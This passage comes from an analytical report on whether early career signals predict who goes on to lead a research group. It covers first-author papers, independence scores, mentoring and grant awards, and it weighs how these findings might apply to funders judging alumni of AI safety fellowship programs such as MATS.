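| 5 | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 67% | 50% |
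| 20 | 80% | 67% |

Penner and colleagues also tested this on artificial careers. When they drew each year's growth at random from the growth of real physicists, a simple forecast did even better than Acuna's model had done on the real careers. The forecast still looked good when they shuffled each year's papers among the researchers, which removed any difference in talent except in how much people wrote.

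When they predicted only the future increase in the h-index, leaving out the h-index a scientist already had, the model had much less predictive power. In *The case for caution in predicting scientists' future impact* (2013), the same group applied Acuna's model to 100 assistant professors of physics and found that it did much worse for people in the first few years of a career than for the sample as a whole. They also cite work by Mazloumian, who found that a scientist's past record predicts later citations to papers already published but can't reliably predict citations to future papers.

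The review *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) concludes that such forecasts are almost entirely unreliable for early-career researchers, which seems a little too strong. In Penner and colleagues' forecasts of future increases, researchers in their third year were about as predictable as more senior ones, and only those in their first two years were clearly less predictable. However, most former fellows are roughly in those first two years when a funder has to decide.

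This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the results from EMBL and Colorado, because their outcome was becoming a group leader, which isn't a running total. It applies more to the outcomes that van Dijk and von Bartheld used, because both depend on counting last-author papers. Those counts don't include the earlier first-author papers, so the overlap is less direct than with the h-index. But a person who writes a lot in one period tends to write a lot in the next, and will reach three last-author papers sooner than an equally independent scientist who writes slowly. Some of the AUC of 0.83 must therefore come from predicting who will keep writing a lot.

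### Are papers a qualification or a talent?

First-author papers could predict who will lead because writing them takes the abilities a lead needs. They could also predict it because the people who award jobs and grants count papers. In that case, papers could predict who becomes a lead even if they didn't show who would be good at it.

Michelson's outcome is especially open to this, since the reviewers who award NIH grants see the applicants' publications. He says that he could not study the reasons for the link, and that it is unclear whether publication count is a useful guide to future impact. There is also some evidence that hiring standards change over time. *A survey-based analysis of the academic job market* cites a study in which evolutionary biologists hired as junior researchers in 2013 had published 22 articles on average, compared with 12.5 for those hired in 2005. It is more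 likely that competition increased and employers raised their standard than that the job came to need nearly twice as much evidence of talent.

In the same survey, however, the number of first-author papers explained only about 2% of the variation in how often faculty applicants' applications led to an offer. But people with weak records may not have applied at all. Committees could also use papers to screen applicants and then choose on other grounds, in which case papers would matter a great deal for becoming a PI but very little among serious candidates.

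Outcomes that no committee decides can help separate the two explanations. If papers reflect a lasting ability, they should also predict how good a person's later work is. Mazloumian's result suggests that they predict it poorly. Duan and colleagues' result for people with two hits suggests that they predict it to some extent, although citations may also depend on a person's reputation and contacts. Ability probably explains some of the link between first-author papers and becoming a lead, and the employers' rule explains a good part of the rest.

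If papers predict leadership in biomedicine mostly because committees reward them, they may predict it less well in AI safety, where the hiring managers MATS interviewed trusted personal knowledge of a candidate more than publications. A funder who gives money only to published fellows will strengthen the link between papers and leadership, and could later mistake it for proof that publishing is a sign of promise.

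The employers' rule also matters for judging programs. A program that helps its fellows publish may help them get lead positions without increasing the number of leads. Suppose ten organisations will each hire one lead this year, choosing the applicants with the most papers. An additional paper could change who is hired but not how many, so the program's alumni would look more successful even though the field had gained no leads.

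### Does any of this transfer to machine learning?

No published study seems to test whether first-author papers predict who will lead a machine learning group. Two studies come close. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracked 3,568 newcomers to natural language processing, but it included only people with at least three first-author papers and examined where they published, not what they went on to do. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) used 22,651 NeurIPS and ICML papers to follow the careers of established researchers as deep learning took over their field. It measured their output and impact, but not whether they led anyone.

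The data for a proper test exist. Public profiles on OpenReview and similar sites gave the year that 1,228 of the newcomers started a doctorate. Somebody could take everyone who began in a given year, count their first-author papers over the next three years, and check after ten years who directs a team. The test would need to include people with no papers, whom the existing work leaves out.

Until someone does this, a funder has to carry over results from biomedicine, and several things change on the way.

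In computer science, as in biology, researchers tend to move towards the end of the author list when they start supervising. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) compared the first three years of 2,036 computer-science professors with their next three, and 70.1% had a smaller share of first-author papers in the later period. But many AI safety leads are not professors. On a company paper with forty authors, the last name may belong to a senior manager or to one of several joint advisers, while the person who directed the project is listed second or third. Someone who runs a team of four at a non-profit may still do experiments and appear first. A test based on last authorship, like van Dijk's, would miss these leads.

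Machine-learning papers often have two or more first authors, marked as having contributed equally. Suppose a program puts 60 fellows into teams of three, and each team writes one paper with all three marked as equal. Counting only the first name listed gives 20 first-author papers, and counting everyone marked as equal gives 60, so two programs with identical output could report figures that differ by a factor of three. Lu and colleagues dealt with this by checking by hand whether each second author was declared a joint first author. A funder could ask programs to do the same and to credit each of three equal authors with a third of a paper, though the count still wouldn't show which of them chose the research question.

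As author lists get longer, a smaller share of authors can be first. At EMBL, the average number of authors on a paper more than doubled between 1995 and 2020, and researchers in later cohorts had fewer first-author papers than those in the first cohort. *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (2018) found the same trend across science, with newer researchers publishing more papers but appearing first on a smaller share of them. A fixed threshold, such as von Bartheld's six papers in ten years, would therefore go out of date even in biomedicine. It doesn't apply to machine learning, which needs its own threshold.

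Many MATS alumni publish on LessWrong, and the databases used in the biomedical studies wouldn't include those posts. A good post can be better evidence of leadership than a paper, because a former fellow often writes it alone about a question they chose, while a fellowship paper usually starts with the mentor's idea. But posts vary enormously, and no reviewer has to approve them. Counting them all would reward people who write quickly, while leaving them out would repeat the problem Engler and Husemann found in PubMed, where whole groups of scientists looked unproductive because the database didn't list the places where they published. In Michelson's data, awardees with no first- or last-author papers did far worse than the rest. A lack of such papers is a much weaker sign in AI safety, because the person may have been publishing elsewhere.

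Lu and colleagues found that a person's publications predicted entry into academic leadership (0.69) but hardly predicted entry into industry research (0.53). This is the most worrying result for a funder, because many MATS alumni work at AI companies. However, it covers entry into industry, not leadership there. Almost 60% of the EMBL alumni working outside academia had a title such as "head", "senior" or "director", but Lu and colleagues didn't test whether papers predicted who got one. An AI company may also value papers more than a drug company does.

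Even after adjusting for all of these differences, checking whether fellows have published anything would barely distinguish between them. About 69% of MATS fellows from the fifth to eighth programs had at least one publication. If 10% of fellows become leads, and all of those leads are among the published fellows, then 14.5% of published fellows will lead. Knowing that a fellow has published can therefore raise the estimate by at most 4.5 points, about as little as knowing that they stayed in the field. A count of first-author papers, or of papers that other researchers used, would identify fewer people and could be more informative. It would also take longer to collect, because few ninth-program fellows had published anything after six months.

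## Do working apart from a mentor and supervising others predict leadership?

Two other early signs are publishing without the mentor on a topic the mentor doesn't work on, and supervising someone else's research. Both are closer to a lead's work than writing first-author papers is.

Working apart from a mentor and supervising others plausibly predict leadership better, but researchers have tested these signs much less. Most of the tests measure whether people stay in academia or how often they are cited.

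### An indicator of independence

The European Research Council, a major science funder, wants Starting Grant applicants to be independent, so it looks for one or a few papers that their PhD supervisor did not co-author. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2019), in *Measuring researcher independence using bibliometric data*, object that supervisors who know the rule can leave their names off a paper.

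Leaving the judgement to reviewers has problems too. Van den Besselaar and Sandström cite research in which reviewers often considered women dependent on their supervisors and men independent, even when the men had followed their supervisors' line of work. Reviewers also disagree about what independence is. Schiffbaenker, Haas and Holzinger (2022), in *The gendered nature of independence in the context of research funding*, interviewed reviewers of a prestigious European grant and found five ideas of independence, only two of them directly about the applicant's relationship with a supervisor.

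Van den Besselaar and Sandström therefore propose a score that anyone can calculate from publication records. Two of its measures describe the researcher's collaboration network, and the other two describe how far the researcher's work has separated from the supervisor's:

- *I*₁ is the supervisor's eigenvector centrality among the researcher's co-authors. People score highly on this if they have written with others who score highly. The researcher always scores 1, so a supervisor near 1 is almost as central to the network as the researcher.
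- *I*₂ is the supervisor's clustering coefficient. Take every pair of people in the network who have both written with the supervisor. The coefficient is the share of those pairs who have also written with each other. A high value suggests that the supervisor belongs to one close group, while the researcher also works with others.
- *I*₃ = *P*ns / *P*all, the researcher's papers without the supervisor divided by all of the researcher's papers.
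- *I*₄ = *T*ns / *T*all, the researcher's topics on which the supervisor is not active divided by all of the researcher's topics.

The overall score is

[(1 − *I*₁) + *I*₂ + *I*₃ + 2*I*₄] / 4

Van den Besselaar and Sandström double the share of own topics because they assume that it runs only from 0 to 0.5. Their definition allows higher values, so a very independent researcher could score more than 1.

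To find the topics, van den Besselaar and Sandström measure how similar two papers are by the references they share. If papers *i* and *j* have *S*ᵢ and *S*ⱼ references and share *F*, their similarity is *F* / √(*S*ᵢ*S*ⱼ). Two papers with 25 and 36 references that share six have a similarity of 6/30, or 0.2. An algorithm then groups similar papers into topics. The analysis includes the supervisor's papers from the ten years before the PhD, because a supervisor sometimes follows a former student into a new topic, which isn't a sign that the student is dependent.

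They tried the score on four scientists, in two pairs from the same specialty. Research managers had seen all four as very promising early in their careers.

| Researcher | Supervisor's centrality (*I*₁) | Supervisor's clustering (*I*₂) | Own papers (*I*₃) | Own topics (*I*₄) | Score | Career |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.76 | Full professor |
| B | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.13 | Left for industry |
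| C | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.89 | Full professor |
| D | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.33 | Left for industry |

A was paired with B, and C with D. B and D, the two who left, had at least as many papers as their counterparts and more citations, so ordinary publication counts would have favoured them. The ERC's rule would not have distinguished between the researchers in either pair, since even B had two papers without the supervisor. D had written a quarter of their papers without either of their two supervisors, but those papers were all on topics the supervisors had been publishing on for years.

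### A fellow with five papers

The calculation is easier to follow with a made-up former fellow who has written five papers, three of them with the mentor.

| Paper | Authors | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fellow, mentor, Ana | Mentor's |
| 2 | Fellow, mentor, Ben | Mentor's |
| 3 | Fellow, mentor | Mentor's |
| 4 | Fellow, Chen | Mentor's |
| 5 | Fellow, Chen, Dina | New |

For *I*₁, each person's centrality is the sum of their co-authors' centralities divided by a constant, which is about 2.95 in this network. Setting the fellow's centrality to 1 gives the mentor 0.74, Ana and Ben 0.59 each, and Chen and Dina 0.51 each. For example, the mentor's co-authors are the fellow, Ana and Ben, so the mentor's centrality is (1 + 0.59 + 0.59) / 2.95 = 0.74. This counts each pair of co-authors once, however often they write together. Giving more weight to repeated co-authorship would raise the mentor's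 centrality to about 0.82 and lower the final score by only 0.02.

For *I*₂, the mentor's three co-authors make three pairs. The fellow has written with both Ana and Ben, but Ana and Ben haven't written with each other, so the coefficient is 2/3. The fellow wrote two of the five papers without the mentor, so *I*₃ is 0.4. One of the fellow's two topics is new, so *I*₄ is 0.5. The score is

[(1 − 0.74) + 0.67 + 0.4 + 2 × 0.5] / 4 = 0.58

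This puts the fellow between A and D, but the score depends heavily on how the algorithm groups paper 5. If the algorithm had grouped it with the mentor's topic, *I*₄ would be zero and the score would fall to 0.33, the same as D's. If the algorithm had instead treated paper 4 as a second new topic, the score would be 0.67. Van den Besselaar and Sandström warn that the topic method doesn't work on small sets of papers, and almost all recent fellows have few papers.

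With even fewer papers, the score can be very misleading. Suppose a fellow has published only one paper, with the mentor and one other person. Everyone in the network has written with everyone else, so the mentor's centrality and clustering are both 1. The score is (0 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.25, almost double B's, although this fellow has never published anything without the mentor. Van den Besselaar and Sandström accept that the indicator can't work when a researcher's co-authors form a single group.

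### Has the score ever predicted anything?

In both pairs, the researcher with the higher score became a professor. If the score were unrelated to who became a professor, this would still happen by chance one time in four. Van den Besselaar and Sandström also knew how all four careers had turned out, and they counted papers from up to two years after the decisive career moment to allow for publication delays.

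They call the study a proof of concept and call for a large-sample test of whether the score predicts success better than other variables. KTH's *Independent researchers progress further* (2019), a news item from Sandström's university, is much less cautious. It says that young researchers who go their own way have a greater chance of being "richly rewarded", but the only data it describes are from the two pairs.

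The study counts leaving the university as failure, so even a perfect result on this test would not show who goes on to lead research at a company, where many former AI safety fellows work. B, for example, went to an industrial research laboratory and may have led a team there.

A large test requires calculating the score for thousands of people. *What is researcher independence and how can it be measured?* (2022), a conference paper, concludes that this is possible with Scopus, a large publication database. The main obstacle was identifying each researcher's supervisor, and the paper suggests assuming it was their most frequent co-author during the PhD. It also concludes that independence from the supervisor is already a good indication of how junior researchers' independence develops. That makes the score more credible as a description of researchers, but it doesn't establish that high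 scorers go on to lead.

Fellowship programs know who mentored whom, so they could skip the hardest step, which is identifying each researcher's mentor. Assuming that the mentor is the most frequent co-author would often be wrong for fellows, because in a team of three that co-author may be another fellow.

### How far should a student move from the mentor's topic?

The largest study of topic choice that measured independence before the outcome is *Research independence* (2024), which covers 42,630 people who earned science, engineering or mathematics doctorates in France between 2004 and 2013. It uses a neural network to compare each thesis abstract with the abstracts of papers the supervisor published around the same time. Independence is 1 minus the similarity of the closest match. For example, one professor had a paper on inflatable tubes. A student who wrote about the buckling of pressurised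 tubes had a closest match with a similarity of 0.94, so an independence of 0.06. Another of the professor's students, who modelled the growth of marine organisms on offshore structures, had an independence of 0.15.

Students whose independence was one standard deviation higher were 1 percentage point more likely to start an academic career. About half of the students started one, so this corresponds to an AUC of about 0.51, almost the same as guessing. The least independent quarter, those closest to their supervisors, were at least 3 points less likely to start one than each of the other quarters, which did not differ from one another. By comparison, students who published at least one paper during the PhD were 31 points more likely to start an academic career.

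This outcome also measures retention rather than leadership. The study counted graduates as having stayed in academia if they published at least one paper with an academic address between two and six years after graduating, whether as professors or on temporary contracts. Among those who stayed, more independent students published slightly more papers but received about 8% fewer citations for each standard deviation increase in independence.

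The more independent students did not get more citations, which suggests that moving further from a mentor's work isn't always better. Xing, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Exaptation*, studied about half a million mentoring records in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They grouped each mentor's and mentee's papers into topics, based on how often other papers cited them together, and measured how far apart the two people's papers were. Mentees at a moderate distance had more citations than those who stayed very close or went very far. Duan and colleagues likewise found that postdocs did better with a moderate change of topic.

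Xing and colleagues also found that most mentees in the top fifth by citations had worked both on their mentors' topics and on new ones. Those who outdid their mentors tended to do so on topics their mentors had given relatively little attention. An AI safety fellow who develops one of the mentor's neglected ideas may therefore be a better prospect than one who leaves the mentor's area completely.

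A funder can't use this distance as an early sign, however, because Xing and colleagues calculated it from everything the two people had published over their careers. The statistical models covered only mentees whose careers had lasted at least 30 years. Every scientist in the data had also published at least 20 papers, so people who went their own way and failed early are missing. A different study would have to test whether the distance after two years predicts anything.

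*Research independence* describes a study by Yoshioka-Kobayashi and Shibayama that came closer to measuring the ability a funder cares about. The study included 188 life science PhD students, and those whose training encouraged them to explore original subjects were more independent in choosing topics after graduating. This suggests that choosing questions is partly a habit that training can build, although the most independent-minded students may have picked that kind of training.

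### Less collaboration, or different collaborators?

A very simple measure would be to ask how much a researcher depends on the same collaborators, without identifying a mentor at all. *Dynamics of co-authorship and productivity across different fields of scientific research*, which compared publication totals for 400 US researchers, also calculated an index, *R*, for this purpose:

*R* = log(*N*) / log(*I*)

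*N* is the number of papers a researcher has written. *I* is the largest number such that *I* co-authors each appear on at least *I* of them. Someone with 30 papers and eight co-authors who each appear on at least eight of them has an *R* of 1.64. With an *I* of four instead of eight, *R* is 2.45, so a higher *R* means less repeated collaboration.

Among the 400 researchers, all in medicine, brain science or infectious disease, 34% led a US federally funded project. Each additional point of *R* was associated with 2.84 times the odds of leading one (95% interval 1.41 to 5.70). The standard deviation of *R* was only 0.35, so a full point is a very large difference. Someone one standard deviation above average would have about 1.4 times the odds, or about a 42% chance instead of 34%.

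The study measured *R* in 2015 and project leadership in April 2016, so many of these people were probably already leading their projects when *R* was measured. The paper suggests that leading a lab could raise *R* because students and postdocs keep joining and leaving, which gives the head new co-authors. In that case, a high *R* would be a result of leadership instead of an early sign of it.

The index is useless for recent fellows in any case. The invented fellow has two co-authors who appear on at least two papers, the mentor and Chen, so *R* is log 5 / log 2, or 2.32. If Chen had co-authored one fewer paper, only the mentor would count, *I* would fall to 1, and *R* would be undefined because log 1 is zero. The study included only researchers with at least 30 papers.

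*Advisor career stage and PhD advisee outcomes* (Hong, Liu and Ni, 2026), a much larger study that measured collaboration before the outcome, seems to point the other way. It matched 250,838 US doctoral students with their advisers. Students with more co-authors per paper during the PhD were more likely to have a faculty position within five years, with about 11% higher odds for each unit on a scale that adjusts for field and year. Both results could be right, because *R* measures repeated work with the same people, and someone who writes each paper with a different large team has many co-authors and a high *R*. Having a variety of collaborators may be what matters, and the network half of the independence score is also meant to measure this.

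### The chaperone effect

Working with an established scientist also appears to help people become senior. Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018), in *The chaperone effect in scientific publishing*, found that scientists are unlikely to appear as senior author in a top multidisciplinary journal unless they have published there before. Many senior authors first published there as junior authors under someone more experienced. The effect is stronger in medicine and biology than in the natural sciences. In high-impact journals, papers by senior authors who had first published there as junior authors also had a higher average impact than papers by senior authors who were new to the journal.

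This finding describes senior authors well, but it does little to predict which junior authors will become senior. Suppose 80 of a journal's 100 senior authors had earlier been among its 2,000 junior authors. Chaperoning would look almost essential, yet only 4% of the chaperoned people would have become senior authors. *Taking census of physics* (2019) found that on average 82% of researchers wrote their first paper in a subfield with somebody who had already published in it. As with retention, a sign this common can't do much to identify future leads.

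The chaperone effect suggests that funders shouldn't count it against recent fellows if all their papers include their mentor. Xing and colleagues found that, in chemistry and neuroscience, papers written with a mentor in the first five years of a career were associated with more citations later, while joint papers after that were associated with fewer. In physics, even the early joint papers were associated with fewer citations. If AI safety resembles chemistry and neuroscience, fellows should work closely with a mentor at first and then separate.

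Papers written without the mentor usually appear too late to inform a yearly renewal, because many fellows will still be on an extension, often with the same mentor. A former fellow who has published none a year after the program may be doing exactly the right thing. If they are still writing only with the mentor after three or four years, that is useful evidence for a funder.

A funder who wants to assess researchers earlier can ask mentors, for each extension project, who proposed the question and what the mentor changed. The answer takes one or two sentences and is more direct evidence of who chose the question than any network statistic computed from five papers.

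### Does supervising others early predict leading?

Some institutions already treat supervision as a sign of independence. The Karolinska Institute in Stockholm lets applicants for promotion to a rank similar to associate professor show independence by having been responsible for supervising a PhD student or guest researcher, according to rules quoted by Van den Besselaar and Sandström.

The large literature on mentoring in science is mostly about how mentors affect their students. Hong and colleagues found that students of early-career advisers had 16% higher odds of a US faculty position than students of mid-career advisers, and 27.5% higher odds than students of late-career ones. In some fields, students of more senior advisers were more likely to reach highly ranked universities. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work, including Malmgren and colleagues (2010), that disagreed about whether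 younger or established advisers help students more. According to *Research independence*, Ma and colleagues (2020) found that protégés who pursued their own ideas were more likely to excel.

All of this research measures only the students' success. No published study seems to test whether junior researchers who take on students early are more likely to lead a group later than similar researchers who don't.

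Such a study would be hard to do in universities because researchers usually can't supervise doctoral students until they have a job that allows it, and by then they are often already leads. The useful cases are earlier, such as a doctoral student who supervises an undergraduate for a summer. However, a professor will probably assign the undergraduate to the most capable doctoral student, so any link with later leadership could just reflect the professor's opinion. The link would still help predict who will lead, but it wouldn't show that supervising made anyone a better lead.

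"Supervising" covers different jobs. One former fellow may answer a newcomer's coding questions for an hour a week. Another may co-supervise a project whose question a senior researcher chose. A third may decide what a newcomer works on, read the results critically and tell them when to stop. Only the third is doing a lead's job, but a program's count of "alumni who mentor" could include all three.

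### When a program appoints its own alumni

MATS has published figures on its alumni's employers, publications, funding and start-ups, but apparently not on how many have returned as mentors. It could count them by comparing its lists of mentors and alumni. Even if every mentor were a former fellow, only about 16% of alumni could be mentoring at once, because MATS has 631 alumni and roughly 100 mentors per cohort.

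The number would also be hard to interpret, because MATS decides who becomes a mentor. Suppose two programs each have 200 equally able alumni, 10 of whom are mentors. One program stays at 60 fellows a year. The other doubles to 120 and, with one mentor for every 1.2 fellows, needs 50 more mentors. It can't find enough senior people, so it appoints 20 of its own alumni. The share of its alumni who mentor rises to 15%, while the other program's stays at 5%, even though the two groups are still equally able. A funder who paid for the expansion could mistake the increase it caused for evidence that the money had produced leaders.

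The shortage also makes becoming a mentor a weaker sign that someone will become a lead. Suppose that 10 of a program's 100 alumni will eventually become leads. If the program can be selective, it might appoint 10 alumni as mentors, including 5 future leads, so each mentor has a 50% chance of becoming a lead. If it needs mentors quickly, it might appoint 30, including 7 future leads, and the chance falls to 23%.

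Appointing alumni as mentors is still sensible because the field is short of supervisors, and a capable former fellow who takes on two juniors eases the shortage whether or not they ever lead a group. Hong and colleagues' results are mildly reassuring about the quality of younger mentors, although an early-career professor has far more research experience than someone a year out of a fellowship. Mentoring may also help alumni become leads by giving them practice and a reason for senior people to notice them.

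Mentoring in a fellowship program is only part of a lead's job. The mentor may choose the question and direct the fellow, but the program finds the fellow and pays for the stipend, the computing and the research manager. A former fellow who has persuaded an employer or funder to pay for a junior colleague has also secured the resources, which is much stronger evidence that they will become a lead.

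Programs should count alumni they appointed as mentors separately from alumni who supervise people at another organisation. For their own appointments, they should also report how many alumni applied and how many places there were. If a program appointed five of 40 applicants, it chose them over other candidates, whereas appointing all of five applicants mainly shows that it needed mentors.

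## Does winning a grant predict leadership or help to cause it?

A former fellow who wins a grant is already doing one part of a lead's job, securing resources. But a grant also changes the winner's prospects more directly than a rating or a paper does, because the money pays for time, computing and perhaps a junior colleague, and the award impresses the next committee. If grant winners become leads more often than other people, the grants may have gone to people who would have become leads anyway, or they may have helped some winners become leads.

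The difference matters most for judging a fellowship, which may deserve little of the credit if a later grant turned someone into a lead.

### The K99/R00 award

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) created the K99/R00 award in 2006 to help postdocs become independent scientists. Winners do up to two years of research under a mentor (the K99 phase), then get up to three years of funding for their own research (the R00 phase), at about the level of a major NIH project grant.

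Schmidt, Boulanger-Espeut and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award (K99/R00)*, followed four groups of people to the end of fiscal year 2022:

- Winners of the award from the National Cancer Institute, one of the NIH's institutes, in fiscal years 2007 to 2017.
- Discussed applicants, who applied in the same years and never won, but whose proposal the review panel discussed at least once.
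- Undiscussed applicants, whose proposals the panel always set aside without discussion, as panels do with roughly the lower half.
- Holders of an F32, an NIH fellowship for postdocs. People apply for it two or three years earlier in their training, so Schmidt and colleagues used F32s from 2005 to 2015.

The main outcome was winning an R01-equivalent grant, a major project grant that biomedical scientists often take as the mark of independence.

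| Group | Applied for a research project grant of their own | Won an R01-equivalent grant | Average years from PhD to first R01-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 89.8% | 65.6% | 10 |
| Discussed applicants | 55.9% | 32.4% | 10 |
| Undiscussed applicants | 47.7% | 18.6% | 11 |
| F32 holders | 38.1% | 20.7% | 10 |

Winning a K99/R00 predicts major grants well. About two thirds of winners got one, twice the share of the discussed applicants. But the award is also rare. Among the early-career scientists who won R01s from the National Cancer Institute in 2020 and 2021, only 14.8% had ever held a K99/R00, so a funder who looked only among award winners would have missed about 85% of them.

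Award winners didn't reach independence any sooner, although the NIH had designed the award to speed this up. The comparison could hide a real gain, because the averages cover only people who eventually won a major grant. Suppose 32 of 100 scientists would have won one after 10 years without the award. If the award helps those 32 win one in 9 years, and helps 33 others who would never have won one do so in 11, the average is still about 10 years. Schmidt and colleagues don't have the data to rule this out, but they don't have evidence of a speed-up either.

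### Why the winners were different

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the award made winners more likely to get a major grant. The comparison can't establish that, because the panel picked the winners for their promise.

Reviewers even try to forecast whether applicants will become independent. In *Guide to assembling a successful K99/R00 application*, Michaely, Bielinski and colleagues (2023) describe how they judge applications at another NIH institute. They ask whether the applicant, after the training and with a paper from the K99 phase, could compete for a tenure-track job, and give a poor score if not. They also want the mentor's letter to confirm how the applicant will separate from the mentor scientifically. A panel that does this well will choose people who are more likely to become independent, even if the money does nothing for them.

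The R00 phase also has part of the outcome built in, because nobody can start it without a tenure-track or equivalent post. Universities don't usually let postdocs apply for research project grants, so Schmidt and colleagues treated a first application as a sign of independence. About 10% of winners never applied, typically because they had gone into industry, moved abroad or failed to find a faculty job, and so had not started the R00 phase. Starting the R00 phase and reaching this measure of independence are therefore almost the same event.

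The award could still help cause independence, because a winner who leaves for a company gives up as much as three years of research money, and a university that hires a winner gets a new professor who brings that money along. In a survey with 193 responses from 352 winners, 95% said the award had helped them compete for a position. But these are winners' own opinions, and winners can't observe what would have happened without the award.

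F32 holders had won a fellowship, but only 20.7% went on to a major grant, compared with 32.4% of discussed applicants, who had failed to win the K99/R00. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that F32 holders may be less committed to academia. The discussed applicants were also further along in their careers, and had shown by applying that they still wanted a faculty post. So a former fellow's application to run a project may be informative even if it fails, and a program that records only successful applications loses that information.

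### Just above the line and just below it

To separate the effect of a grant from the winner's ability, researchers compare applicants who barely won with applicants who barely lost, a method called regression discontinuity design. Suppose a panel ranks 60 proposals and has money for 12. The applicants ranked 12th and 13th are probably about equally good, but only one gets a grant. If the winners' careers differ consistently from the losers' across many such pairs, the grant is the likely cause.

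Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied the Dutch Veni grant in *The Matthew effect in science funding*. The grant gives €250,000 to researchers who have recently finished a PhD, and the Dutch research council awarded it strictly by score. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
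|---|---|---|
| Applied for the council's mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor in 2018, 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Applicants one step apart elsewhere in the ranking did not differ in this way, which is good evidence that the grant caused the gap. After eight years the narrow winners had raised about €180,000 more than the narrow losers, not counting the Veni grant itself. The grant made them more likely to win further funding and become professors, but they had no advantage in publications, citations or h-index.

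Part of the gap comes from narrow losers applying less often for the next grant. Bol and colleagues found that they were no more likely than narrow winners to have left academia or moved abroad. Of every 100 narrow losers, 40 applied and 10 won (a 25% success rate), while of every 100 narrow winners, 59 applied and 26 won (44%). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%, closing about 5 points of the 16-point gap. The rest could reflect reviewers who were impressed by the first grant, or better proposals from people who had more time to write them.

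The Dutch result means that a grant can predict leadership partly because winning one helps people become leaders. But the prediction isn't strong among people this close to the funding cutoff. If equal numbers won and missed the grant, winning would predict who became a professor with an AUC of about 0.56.

Other comparisons of near-equal applicants mostly count papers. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) covers everyone who applied for an NIH postdoctoral fellowship between 1980 and 2000. Winning led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. The study didn't measure leadership.

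In an earlier working paper, *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren found that a standard research grant also added only about one paper, or 7%. They suggest that researchers who are turned down for one grant find money elsewhere. If that is right, the effect of a grant should depend on how many other funders there are. AI safety has one dominant philanthropic funder, so a rejection could do more damage there than in US biomedicine. It could also do less, since a good machine-learning researcher who fails to get a grant can often get a job at a company.

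*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) is a more recent British comparison of 814 people who reached the final stage of an early-career competition at the Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. Stavropoulou and Viney reweighted the winners and losers so that the two groups matched on age, earlier funding, publications and other characteristics, instead of using the funding line. Winners later raised much more research money, but overall they published no more and received no more citations than losers. Among women, winners received more citations.

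The income gap is probably too large. Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 losers who had won an early-career award from a different funder, to compare people with an award to people without one. Those 45 were a tenth of the losers at the final stage and presumably among the most fundable, so leaving them out makes losing look worse for a career than it was.

### How large is the effect elsewhere?

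The Dutch gap of 16 points may be unusual. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the comparison with 109,624 applications to 14 programs at six funders in Europe and Canada. Overall, 26% of people who had won early funding later won more from the same funder, compared with 15% of people who had not. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, it was 20% compared with 18%, a gap of about 3 points before rounding. The grant therefore accounted for only about 3 points of the overall difference, and most of the rest came from existing differences between winners and other applicants.

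Even that small effect is uncertain. Traag and colleagues estimate a probability of about 9% that the near-winners had no advantage. Most of these programs also had no strict cut-off, so the researchers had to estimate one. They couldn't follow people from one funder to another, so they would miss rejected applicants who succeeded elsewhere.

They agree with Bol and colleagues that applying matters. For an applicant of average quality, their model estimates a 36% chance of applying again within five years after a success, compared with 29% after a rejection. But they found no sign that reviewers scored earlier winners more generously. If the main problem is that good people stop applying, a funder can address it cheaply by telling strong unsuccessful applicants how close they came and inviting them to try again.

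### Does a narrow loss make people better?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 623 junior scientists who narrowly missed an R01 grant between 1990 and 2005 with 561 who narrowly won one. The two groups were indistinguishable beforehand on 11 measures, including publications, citations and the standing of their institutions.

Wang and colleagues estimate that narrowly missing a grant gave a scientist a 12.6% chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH's records over the next ten years. The near-losers who stayed published about as many papers as the winners, but more of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most cited 5% in their field, compared with 13.3% for the winners. Wang and colleagues argue that the setback itself improved the people who persisted.

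The near-losers may have done better only because the weaker ones had left. Wang and colleagues tried to allow for this by removing the winners with the fewest highly cited papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-losers still did better.

Traag and colleagues doubt that this correction is enough. Suppose there are 100 near-winners and 100 near-losers, and each group includes 20 highly cited people. Forty winners reapply, more or less at random, so about 8 of them are highly cited. Only 20 losers reapply, but 16 are highly cited people who think they have a good chance. Among those who reapply, 80% of the losers and 20% of the winners are highly cited, although nobody has improved. Deleting the 20 least cited winners raises the winners' share only to 40%.

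In Traag and colleagues' data, near-losers who applied again tended to have more citations than the corresponding winners even before the first decision, so the rejection can't have caused that difference. Wang and colleagues had found no such earlier difference among the people who stayed in their sample, so this may not fully explain their results. But the near-losers' later advantage also disappeared for all six funders when Traag and colleagues looked at ten years instead of five. A referee of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* pointed out that even the five-year effect seems to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

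A former fellow who narrowly missed a grant is about as able as one who narrowly won, and is somewhat more likely to leave the field. If they are still in the field a year later, their lack of a grant is only weak evidence against them. It would still be a mistake to treat rejection as good for people, or to prefer former fellows who have failed once.

### How well do panels choose?

The near-loser studies cover only applicants close to the funding cutoff, so they don't show whether panels are good at sorting the whole pool. Comparing winners with losers can't show this either, because the winners also got the money.

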